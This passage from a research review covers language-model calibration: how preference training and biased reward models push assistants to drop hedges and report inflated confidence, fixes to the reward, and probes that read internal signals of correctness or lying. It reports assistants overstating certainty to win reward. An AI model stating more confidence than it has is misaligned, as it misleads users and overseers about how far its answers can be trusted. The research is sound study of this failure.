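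Qwen3 30B improved in a more useful way. Its Brier score for phrases fell from 0.49 to 0.06, which is possible only if it rated right options well above wrong ones. Its knowledge was the same in both versions of the conversation, so lack of access to that knowledge can't explain its poor ratings of answers in its own turn. Llama 3.1 70B hardly improved, from 0.38 to 0.35, so the correction is not reliable across models.

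### When reported confidence looks better

These results seem to conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that models trained on human preferences often gave better-calibrated confidence when asked for it than their answer probabilities did. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and the chat version of Llama 2 70B on trivia, science questions and TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. Most of the companies didn't reveal token probabilities, so the researchers sampled ten answers per question and used the share that agreed with the commonest one. They compared this with the probability that the model reported for its best guess, and with the one it reported after listing four guesses. For GPT-4, the ECE was:

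| Questions | Share of sampled answers | Reported, one guess | Reported, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Asking the model for several guesses usually helped, perhaps because it had to consider that another answer might be right, but asking it to reason step by step did not. Phrases such as "Almost certain" worked about as well as numbers once the researchers converted them to numbers using a survey of how 123 people understood the phrases.

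The gains were mostly in calibration. Tian and colleagues also measured how well each score identified the answers worth keeping. On trivia, GPT-4's reported confidence did about as well as a score based on its sampled answers, and Claude 1's did clearly worse. The results for Llama 2 were mixed.

The studies conflict in part because they compare different things. Tian and colleagues compared two measures within a post-trained assistant, the confidence it reports and the share of its samples that give the same answer, and never asked a base model for its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared each measure before and after post-training. Post-training can make both measures worse and still leave reported confidence the better of the two, if it has pushed the model toward giving the same answer every time. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that researchers shouldn't expect the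 share of samples to match a model's confidence, because always giving the most likely answer maximizes accuracy.

Measured calibration error also depends on which answers researchers ask about. Suppose an assistant reports 90% confidence in everything. If researchers ask only about its best guesses on easy trivia, and 85% of those are right, the error is 5 points. If they ask about all four options of every question, only 25% are right and the error is 65 points. Real models vary their confidence more than this. GPT-4 reported lower confidence on the questions about misconceptions, but was still overconfident.

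Assistants can overstate their confidence on hard questions even when they rate only their chosen answers. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), assistants answered 16% to 29% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question. Their reported confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities. The token probabilities were the better guide to accuracy in this test, unlike in Tian and colleagues' trivia test.

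The ranking of reported and token probabilities can even change for the same answers, depending on the text before them. Kim and Kang asked five open assistants for a guess and the probability that it was correct, on four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its reported probability fixed and measured the answer's token probability in different contexts. After the question alone, the token probabilities averaged 0.15 and had an AUROC of 0.57. After the full prompt that had produced the answer, they averaged 0.73 and had an AUROC of 0.76. The reported probabilities had an AUROC of 0.70, between the two. Most of the change in token probabilities came from the instructions in the prompt. The change was smaller in the base versions of the same models, so a measured loss of calibration after post-training may depend partly on the text that researchers put before the answer.

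## Human preferences and reward models

The shift from hedges to strengtheners appears during preference training, but that stage changes many things at once. If raters cause the shift, they must score hedged answers lower, the reward model must learn to do the same, and training on the reward model's scores must then make the assistant hedge less. Researchers have mostly tested these steps one at a time.

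### From a rater's choice to a model's wording

A rater who compares two answers usually leaves no reason for the choice. The record shows only that for a prompt $x$, the answer $y_c$ beat the answer $y_r$. Developers fit the reward model $R$ to these records by minimizing

$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater picks the first answer. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%.

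Suppose raters see many pairs of answers that differ only in the words "I think", and they choose the plain answer 55% of the time. The reward model's loss is smallest when it also predicts 55%, which requires it to score the plain answer ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 higher. The reward model therefore learns to favor leaving out "I think", even though the raters may not mean to penalize doubt or notice that they do.

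Reinforcement learning then moves the assistant toward answers with high scores, while a penalty keeps it close to the model it started from. Let $\beta$ be the weight of the penalty and $\pi_0(y)$ the probability that the starting model gives an answer $y$. If training ran to completion, the new probability would be

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

A small $\beta$ magnifies every difference in reward. For a starting model that hedges 20% of its answers, the gap of 0.20 has these effects:

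| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Share of answers with a hedge after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 0.5% |

With a weight of 1, the odds of a hedge change only by the raters' ratio of 55 to 45. With smaller weights, a slight preference becomes nearly uniform behavior. The training runs in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* started with weights of 0.01 and 0.05. Real training stops well short of this limit, so the table shows how far a small bias could grow and doesn't predict how far it will.

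Optimization also reinforces true answers to the extent that raters reward them. But an assistant can give the right fact only if it has learned it, while it can drop "I think" from any answer. When it doesn't know the answer, changing its tone is one of the few ways it can raise its score.

### Hedges in preference data

To find out what raters actually chose, Zhou and colleagues searched four preference datasets for their lists of strengtheners and weakeners. Two came from OpenAI and contained web-based answers and summaries, one was Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" set, and one was a synthetic set. Each pairs a chosen text with a rejected one:

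| Text contains | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| A weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| A strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Weakeners and strengtheners were both significantly more common in rejected texts, but the differences were small. About 47% of the texts with a weakener and 48% of those with a strengthener were chosen.

In direct pairwise comparisons, raters chose texts with weakeners 8% less often than texts with strengtheners and 9% less often than plain texts. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners, so their bias is against doubt rather than for certainty. An assistant that learned exactly these preferences would use a marker of certainty or doubt only when it had to, and would then choose "I'm sure" over "I'm not sure", as most of the assistants Zhou and colleagues tested did.

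The counts don't show that raters disliked the hedges themselves. Hedged answers may also be worse answers, as they often were in the multiple-choice test by Zhou and colleagues, so raters who cared only about accuracy would reject more of them. In a summary, a hedge that the original text lacks is a mistake. To isolate the effect of wording, an experimenter has to change an answer's tone without changing its content.

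### Experiments with human judges

In their 2023 paper *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness, and found that annotators were less likely to notice factual errors in the assertive ones. This is a different problem from raters disliking hedges. A rater may want the true answer but be unable to check it, and take a firm tone as a sign that the facts are right. Telling raters to value accuracy wouldn't fix this, because they already believe they are rewarding it. The paper also offers preliminary evidence that training on human feedback disproportionately increases the assertiveness of a model's answers.

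Other features of style can also make people less cautious. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". The researchers attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the tendency to assume that machines lack human intuition and judgment.

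A chatbot can chat warmly and still say "I'm not sure", so the study's results on conversational tone carry over to assertive tone only in showing that delivery can change how much people trust false content. The study is weaker evidence about preference training, where raters choose between two answers to the same prompt. Tone can influence the reward model only when it differs between those answers. If both are conversational, raters trust both more and the choice is unaffected.

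### What reward models do with hedged answers

Reward models can be much more biased than the raters' choices. Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, trained on the same four datasets. They gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with responses that used 30 phrasings assistants commonly produce. Plain responses scored 4.03 on average, responses with strengtheners 0.82, and responses with weakeners −1.86.

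Under the pairwise formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain responses and weakeners means a rater would pick the plain one more than 99% of the time. The raters' actual preference was much weaker. The test probably explains much of the difference, because the reward model scored bare openings such as "I think it's", with no city after them, which were unlike anything in its training data. The scores show that it reacts to the phrases, but not whether a hedge affects the score more than a correct answer does.

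*One Bias After Another*, published in March 2026, tested five reward models, including the same OpenAssistant model, on responses that did include answers. The questions came from four sets covering general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics. Each question had a right answer and a wrong one, both written in a plain and a hedged version. The plain version was "The answer is" followed by the answer, and the hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model should score the plain right answer highest, then the hedged right answer, then the hedged wrong answer, and the plain wrong answer lowest.

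The five models mostly failed at the bottom of this order. The first two columns of numbers below are averages over the four question sets, and the last shows how much less often the model ranked the right answer above the wrong one when only the right answer had a hedge:

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong answer | Loss of accuracy from the hedge |
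|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |

The average loss was 22.6 percentage points. Hedged right answers beat unhedged wrong ones in only 44% of comparisons, less often than chance. The one exception was the AllenAI model on questions with plausible wrong options, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time.

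The table also suggests that the penalty for hedging in the earlier test by Zhou and colleagues was not just a fault of an old, weak reward model. The OpenAssistant model had the smallest penalty of the five and was by far the weakest, ranking the better response first in only 26% of cases on a general benchmark, while the other four scored between 70% and 89%. Those newer models lost two to three times as much accuracy as the OpenAssistant model when the right answer had a hedge.

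The experiment used only one hedge, which also made the answer about eight words longer. Part of the penalty may be for length, since the four newer models in the same study often failed to recognize correct answers to mathematics problems when the answers were wordy. Testing a neutral opening of the same length would have separated the two effects. But eight extra words alone are unlikely to explain such large losses.

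*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) takes the rater explanation further than this evidence allows. It argues that raters reward fluent, complete answers and penalize admissions of uncertainty, and that "truth carries no gradient" in the resulting training. But the four newer reward models ranked a right answer above a wrong one in 75% to 85% of mathematics comparisons when neither was unusually long, so training against them would reward truth as well as directness. The reward for directness is, however, large enough to cancel the reward for truth when the right answer is hedged and the wrong one is not.

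The researchers could remove much of the bias without retraining. They averaged the reward model's internal activity over hedged answers and over plain ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents hedging. They then subtracted that direction from the activity before the model computed its score. Average accuracy on the general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. On the MMLU questions, Skywork Llama 8B ranked the hedged right answer above the plain wrong one 73% of the time, up from 46%.

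The corrected model also scored hedges differently depending on whether it could answer the question. On MMLU questions where it ranked the plain answers correctly, it scored the plain right answer above the hedged one 65% of the time, compared with 34% where it ranked them incorrectly. Before the correction, both figures were about 99%. The reward model thus contained some information about which answers deserved a hedge, but a general penalty on hedging had hidden it.

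The experiments tested only the reward models, not assistants trained against them. To show that this bias causes assistants to drop their hedges, researchers would have to train two copies of one assistant, one against the original reward model and one against the corrected one, and count the hedges in their right and wrong answers. Researchers have already run a similar experiment on confidence that models report as a number.

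### Changing the reward for reported confidence

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* measures verbal confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. On common-sense questions, openly available models gave a range of scores before preference training and almost only high scores afterward. This happened with both reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization.

They then tested whether reward models favour high scores. They took pairs of answers from a benchmark for reward models and added a random score to each, between 0 and 3 for low confidence or between 7 and 10 for high confidence. The figures below come from a reward model called ArmoRM, from an assistant trained with direct preference optimization (Tulu 2), which can serve as a reward model, and from the Llama 3 reward model that the researchers later corrected:

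| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 | Llama 3, original | Llama 3, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer beats worse one, no scores | 92% | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| Better answer with low score beats worse one with high score | 41% | 64% | 48% | 69% |
| Better answer: high score beats low score | 97% | 60% | 97% | 64% |
| Worse answer: high score beats low score | 87% | 59% | 94% | 38% |

Adding a random number at the end was enough to reverse many of ArmoRM's judgments. The original Llama 3 reward model favoured high confidence in bad answers almost as consistently as in good ones. Tulu 2 had a much weaker bias, so not every method of learning from preferences produces it to the same degree. The benchmark's makers decided which answers counted as good or bad, and for a chat request their preference may have little to do with factual correctness.

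Raters probably didn't teach the reward models this bias directly by favouring overconfident scores. The researchers note that prompts in preference datasets rarely ask for a confidence score and answers rarely include one. A reward model trained without such scores has to generalize from something else, perhaps raters' preference for unhedged text or a broad association between high numbers and good things.

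The researchers corrected the reward in two ways. One was to train the reward model further on four versions of each pair: the better answer $y_c$ with a high score $h_c$ and a low one $l_c$, and the worse answer $y_r$ with a high score $h_r$ and a low one $l_r$. The loss for each group of four was

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h_c)-R(y_c,l_c)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l_r)-R(y_r,h_r)\bigr).$$

It falls when high confidence raises the reward of the better answer and lowers the reward of the worse one. As the last column of the table shows, the corrected model favoured low confidence for worse answers, and its judgments of answers without scores barely changed.

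The other correction leaves the reward model alone. During reinforcement learning, the training program removes the confidence score, has the reward model score the bare answer as $\hat{r}$, and compares that with a running average $\bar{r}$ of earlier rewards. The assistant's final reward is

$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r}-\bar{r})(s-0.5),$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the average is 0, an answer worth 1 earns 1.8 at 90% confidence and only 0.2 at 10%. For an answer worth −1, 90% confidence makes the reward −1.8, and 10% confidence makes it −0.2.

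The researchers trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and tested them on six question sets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. These are the averages over all 24 combinations:

| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 0.38 | 0.56 | 57% |
| Ordinary reward, no requests for confidence | 0.36 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Ordinary reward, some requests for confidence | 0.39 | 0.53 | 59% |
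| Corrected reward model, some requests | 0.31 | 0.56 | 60% |
| Corrected reward formula, some requests | 0.30 | 0.56 | 60% |

The paper reports that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, but its detailed results are mixed. Calibration error rose in 11 of the 24 combinations and fell in 13. It rose in 15 combinations when a quarter of the single-question training prompts asked for a confidence score, which allowed the ordinary reward model to act on the scores. For Llama 3 answering without reasoning, AUROC fell to 0.51, so the model's reported confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

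The cleanest comparison is between the ordinary and the corrected reward model on the same prompts, because only the reward differs. The correction lowered the calibration error in all 24 combinations, by 8 percentage points on average, which is strong evidence that a reward can inflate reported confidence. It also raised AUROC slightly, from 0.53 to 0.56, but only back to its starting level. The corrected reward mainly made the models less overconfident. It didn't help them identify their errors, and their calibration errors remained large.

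The form of the reward may be part of the reason. In the corrected formula, the reward changes linearly with stated confidence. The best score is therefore 10 whenever the model expects an above-average answer and 0 whenever it expects a below-average one, so a model that followed this incentive perfectly would never say 7. The extra loss for the reward model has a similar drawback because it also favors only high scores on better answers and low scores on worse ones. Under the Brier score, by contrast, the best report is the model's actual chance of being right. Neither correction used the right answers to the questions, so the models learned to match their confidence to a reward model's estimate of quality.

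The correction worked better when the researchers applied it to direct preference optimization. On Mistral 7B, average calibration error fell from 0.36 to 0.22 and AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.63. A control model trained further on the same answer pairs, without the confidence scores, reached 0.28 and 0.57. More than half of the improvement in calibration came from the additional training, while most of the improvement in discrimination came from the confidence scores. Training on scores that suited the answers helped the model use information it already had, though an AUROC of 0.63 is still low.

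Correcting the reward did little harm to performance in ordinary conversation. On MT-Bench, which scores multi-turn dialogue out of 10, Llama 3 scored 8.00 with the ordinary reward and 8.05 with the corrected one. Developers therefore did not have to accept the overconfident scores to get a more helpful assistant.

### Models trained on automatically checked tasks

Much recent post-training uses a program to check answers, and raters' preferences cannot affect the reward from such a program. A program that checks only the final result still encourages guessing, but it ignores hedges, so it gives a model no reason to drop them. If rater preference causes unhedged answers, a model that went straight from pretraining to checked tasks should keep its base model's hedging habits. If it stopped hedging, that would be evidence against this explanation.

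That comparison is hard to find because developers rarely train only on tasks whose answers a program can check. Olmo 3 went through preference tuning before its final reinforcement learning, and a tone learned during preference tuning could survive later training that doesn't grade it. Requests for advice or essays have no answer a program can check, so developers still need human preferences or a reward model to train on them. Raters can also influence a model indirectly if a developer fine-tunes it on answers from an older assistant whose tone came from preference training.

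The reasoning that models write before answering partly shows how they write with less influence from raters, since training on checked tasks usually rewards only the result. In tests by Gani and colleagues, QwQ-32B's reasoning steps were well short of fully decisive. If raters' preferences make models sound certain, their reasoning should contain more hedging than their ordinary answers. But people also hedge more while working through a problem than when reporting a result, so a model that imitated them would show the same difference.

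## Probes for an internal signal of correctness

Better rewards can match a model's stated certainty to its knowledge only if something inside the model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Under the lack-of-access explanation, little or nothing does. Researchers test this with probes, which read a model's internal activity directly. Probe studies look for information the model could use, whether or not its statements reflect it, and mostly don't measure the wording of answers or verbal confidence.

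### How to build a probe

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which researchers call a hidden state. The usual probe is a linear classifier. It multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is right:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

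Reward models use the same function $\sigma$ to turn a difference between scores into a probability. The probe learns only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$.

To train a probe, researchers put many questions to the model, compare each answer with a reference answer and label it 1 for right or 0 for wrong. They record the hidden state at a given layer and token. Then they adjust $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ is high for right answers and low for wrong ones, without changing the model. They choose the best layer on a separate set of questions and test the probe on questions used in neither step. A linear classifier can do very little computation, so if it scores well, the hidden state must already contain information that correlates with correctness.

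### Early findings

In one of the first large studies, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) took models with up to 52 billion parameters that had only been pretrained and trained them to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The researchers called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". The training target for each trivia question was the share of correct answers among 30 samples. On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.86. This was not strictly a probe, because the training adjusted the whole model and could have created some of the signal.

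P(IK) also changed with the information in the prompt. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave an 18% chance that it knew the answer. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the figure rose to 78%.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's hidden states, without changing the model itself. The classifier labelled 71% to 83% of new statements correctly, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. Azaria and Mitchell found it more reliable than the probability the model assigned to a statement, which also depends on the statement's length and how common its words are.

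Reading a ready-made statement is different from answering a question. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let four models answer questions from ten datasets freely and looked for the tokens with the strongest error signal. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the best place to read is "Hartford", the part that makes the answer right or wrong. These are the AUROCs for two of the models:

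| Score | Trivia, Mistral 7B | Trivia, Llama 3 8B | Mathematics, Mistral 7B | Mathematics, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| P(True), read at the exact answer | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
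| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The probe at the exact answer had the highest score, though on trivia with Llama 3 it beat the token probabilities by only 0.04. The scores at the end of the question show that a fair amount of signal was present before the model had written anything.

Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose among them. Accuracy rose on all three tasks, and by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions, including those that Mistral usually got wrong but sometimes got right. On these questions, the probe used the hidden states to pick out a correct answer that the model seldom gave.

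### Knowledge that the output does not show

That result suggests that a model can contain a fact without being likely to state it, but it doesn't define what counts as containing one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers to one question. Let $\Omega$ be all the pairs made of one correct answer $a$ and one plausible incorrect answer $\tilde{a}$, and let $S$ be any method of scoring answers with the model. The degree of knowledge is

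$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbf{1}\bigl[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\bigr],$$

the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. A model knows the fact perfectly, according to $S$, when $K = 1$.

External scoring methods use only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, while internal ones may use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal method gives a higher average $K$ than every external method, by a margin too large to be due to chance.

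Gekhman and colleagues tested three models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) on four kinds of fact (a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label and a book's author). This made 12 setups with about 1,700 test questions total. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, had a language model grade them, and added the correct answer by hand if the model being tested had never produced it. The external scores were the answer's probability, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The internal score came from a linear probe.

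In all 12 setups the probe gave a higher average $K$ than the best external score. The gap, relative to the external score, averaged 57% for Gemma, 14% for Llama and 40% over the three models. Llama's gap was small because its P(True) was a good guide to correctness. Llama could often recognize a correct answer that it was unlikely to write.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's scores for six possible answers were:

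| Answer | Correct? | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

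By the definition, Gemma knows perfectly who makes the bus, yet it answers "BMW" most of the time. The probe gives "BMW" a 2% chance of being right and "Volvo", the correct answer, only 8%. Perfect ranking within a question therefore doesn't guarantee a usable confidence score. A model that hedged whenever the probe fell below 50% would hedge on every answer in the table, including the correct one.

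For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. Yet in 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the hand-added correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. For example, the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" above "BMW". It would have done the reverse if it had only learned to recognize answers the model finds natural. It could have learned that shortcut because its right training examples were the model's own first-choice answers, while its wrong ones came from more random sampling.

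A more serious objection is that the definition compares an internal method with all possible external ones, but the study tried only three. The probe also learned from about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four kinds, while the external scores had no such training. This training may account for some of the gap, and a better way of asking the model could narrow it. Gekhman and colleagues also tried asking the model to state its confidence as a number, but this worked poorly on these questions.

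Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, while a perfect judge would have reached 44.3%. The probe picked a wrong answer for nearly half of the questions that had a right answer among the samples. The hidden states held more information about correctness than the output showed, but far less than the model needed to identify its errors.

### Errors that look like recall

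*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) argues that probes mostly detect whether a model is recalling something it learned, rather than whether its answer is true. A model may correctly answer "Chicago" when asked where Barack Obama studied, because its training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together. It may give the same answer for the same reason when asked where he was born, and be wrong. If asked about someone absent from its training text, such as "Brenda Johnston", it has nothing to recall and produces a plausible city.

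To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the tokens that name the subject to later tokens and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer an associated error if it depended on the subject more than right answers did on average, and an unassociated error otherwise. Of 12,293 prompts, Llama 3 8B completed 3,506 correctly, 1,406 with an associated error and 7,381 with an unassociated one.

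They then tried to tell each kind of error from right answers, training a separate probe for each. The AUROCs for Llama 3 8B were:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
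| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The probes detected unassociated errors easily but did much worse on associated ones. Token probabilities did not help detect associated errors. Results were similar for Mistral 7B. Agreement among repeated answers also did not reliably distinguish associated errors from correct answers.

Associated errors resemble right answers partly because Cheang and colleagues classified errors as associated when they depended strongly on the subject. They acknowledge this for their attention results. But they also disrupted the hidden states directly, at the subject's name and at the last token, and this affected right answers and associated errors in much the same way.

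The conflict with "Inside-Out" is smaller than it looks because the two studies read the model's activity at different points. Cheang and colleagues traced it up to the last token of the prompt, before the model answers, while Gekhman and colleagues recorded it after the model had processed the question and a complete answer. A hidden state at the end of "Barack Obama was born in the city of" can show that the model is drawing on what it learned about Obama, but it may not yet contain any check of "Chicago" against the question. Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a representation of confidence forms just after the answer also favours reading later. The Volvo error looks like an associated one, since "B58" probably triggered an association with BMW, and the probe still scored it low.

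The two studies also test different abilities. A model that ranks Honolulu above Chicago as Obama's birthplace has some information about the fact. To flag "Chicago" as wrong after giving that answer, the model would need to score it lower than its right answers to other questions. Cheang and colleagues tested this second ability, which a user who sees one answer at a time depends on.

### Probes on a model's own answers

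The early results with true and false statements may also have come from an easy test. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, closely reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's results but criticized the statements, because most of the false ones were made by swapping in a random wrong value, as in "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A model rarely writes such a sentence, so detecting it is weak evidence that a probe can detect the model's own mistakes.

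Servedio and colleagues first replaced these statements with false ones that the model itself found plausible. The best average accuracy for Llama 2 7B fell from 83% to 74–77%, depending on which statements the probe had trained on. They then trained and tested probes on the models' own answers to trivia questions, asking each question ten times and keeping only the questions that the model got right about half the time. Average accuracy was 55–59%, and about half of the answers were true.

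Keeping only those questions makes the test much harder. Every question contributes about as many right answers as wrong ones, so recognizing a difficult question or an obscure subject doesn't help a probe, which has to tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question. The near-chance results therefore suggest that much of the success of other probes comes from judging questions rather than answers. But the probes in this test read the last token, where Orgad and colleagues found a weaker signal than in the answer itself, and the two models were older than those in "Inside-Out". Gekhman and colleagues, whose probe also had to compare answers to the same question, found a real but modest signal there.

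### Correctness or familiarity

A model could score well on most probe tests even if it encoded only how familiar a topic is. People whose Wikipedia pages get many views appear often in training text, and models answer more questions about them correctly. In a table from Cheang and colleagues, page views alone detected unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87, without access to the model.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a probe on the hidden state at the end of a programming task's description to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass, with an AUROC of 0.88. The length of the description alone gave 0.66, so the probe used more than length. Because the model had not yet written any code, the probe must have been predicting how hard the task was for the model.

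*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that question features combined with token probabilities predicted correctness about as well as a probe on the hidden states did, with AUROCs of 0.681 and 0.683. Adding the hidden states to these features raised the AUROC by about 0.05. The paper also compared right and wrong responses to the same question, before either had stated its answer. The hidden-state probe scored 0.74 on this comparison, but there were only 73 pairs. In a second set of pairs, the right response stated its answer later 78% of the time, so the probe may have detected how close the model was to answering.

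*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a family of Polish models, concludes that a model recognizes a person or thing long before it has reliable facts about them. A signal based on recognition would therefore be most misleading for subjects the model has seen often enough to recognize but too rarely to learn about.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether their score, P(IK), reflects what a particular model knows or only how hard the questions are. They took two models of the same size, trained on different text, and compared their scores on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, each model should score both groups of questions alike. Model A's P(IK) averaged 0.46 on the questions only it got right and 0.41 on those only model B got right. Model B's averaged 0.48 on its own questions and 0.41 on A's. P(IK)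 therefore contains some information specific to each model, but the gap of about 6 percentage points is small compared with the difference in scores between easy and hard questions.

The signal may also track whether the model believes its answer is correct, a judgement that is usually but not always right. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models answer mathematics and film questions and then asked each whether it believed its own answer. A probe that tracks correctness should score right answers that the model rejected above wrong answers that it endorsed. Conventional probes often scored the wrong answers higher.

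Lu then estimated one direction in the hidden states associated with being right and another associated with the model's approval. The approval direction worked when transferred from mathematics to films and from films to mathematics, but the correctness direction scored below chance on the same test. Lu kept only answers that the model judged right or wrong with at least 70% certainty, so the result applies to cases where the model firmly misjudges its answers and doesn't show how common they are. In those cases, the part of the signal that transfers between subjects would not help the model correct itself, because it repeats the model's mistaken judgement.

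Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, studied where the signal comes from. In 12 models and four question sets, they blocked the flow of information from the key words of the question to everything after them, and checked whether the probe's prediction changed. For some answers it did, because the probe had been relying on the link between question and answer. They call these cases question-anchored. For others the prediction stayed nearly the same, even when the model was given only its own answer, without the question. In these cases, which they call answer-anchored, the signal comes from the text the model has written.

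Question-anchored answers were more often right than answer-anchored ones and concerned better-known subjects. This fits the distinction Cheang and colleagues draw between recalling and making something up. However, the sorting may exaggerate the pattern. If a probe tends to classify answers as wrong when it lacks information from the question, the classifications that change will mostly be those that were originally "right". Those answers are more likely to be correct, so the question-anchored group would be more accurate for that reason alone.

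Using both kinds of signal improved detection. With Llama 3 8B, an ordinary probe had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.89 on the four question sets, and a version that adjusted for the pathway had AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.94. P(True) stayed between 0.50 and 0.56. However, an answer-anchored signal can indicate only that an answer seems invented, not whether it fits the question, so it can miss a wrong answer that names a real city, such as "Chicago".

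### Whether a probe works on other questions

If models had one general signal for being right, a probe trained on trivia should also work on mathematics. In Kadavath and colleagues' study, P(IK) trained only on trivia scored 0.93 on arithmetic but 0.69 on programming, 0.62 on school mathematics problems and 0.61 on predicting the last word of a passage. After training on trivia, arithmetic, programming and passages, it scored 0.75 on the school mathematics problems, which it had not been trained on.

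Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scored above chance, but they rarely beat token probabilities, which need no training. When they did, it was mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The measure also overstates how well the probes transfer, because it counts an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 on the grounds that the signal is present but reversed. Someone using the probe on new questions would not know to reverse its scores.

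A probe trained on one type of statement can give reversed results on another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B scored above 0.95 on the type of statement they were trained on and transferred well among five types of truth. But a probe trained on lies told in a setting where the expected answer was inverted scored only 0.28 on the other types. Training on all the types at once gave high scores on each, so there may be a shared signal that narrow training misses.

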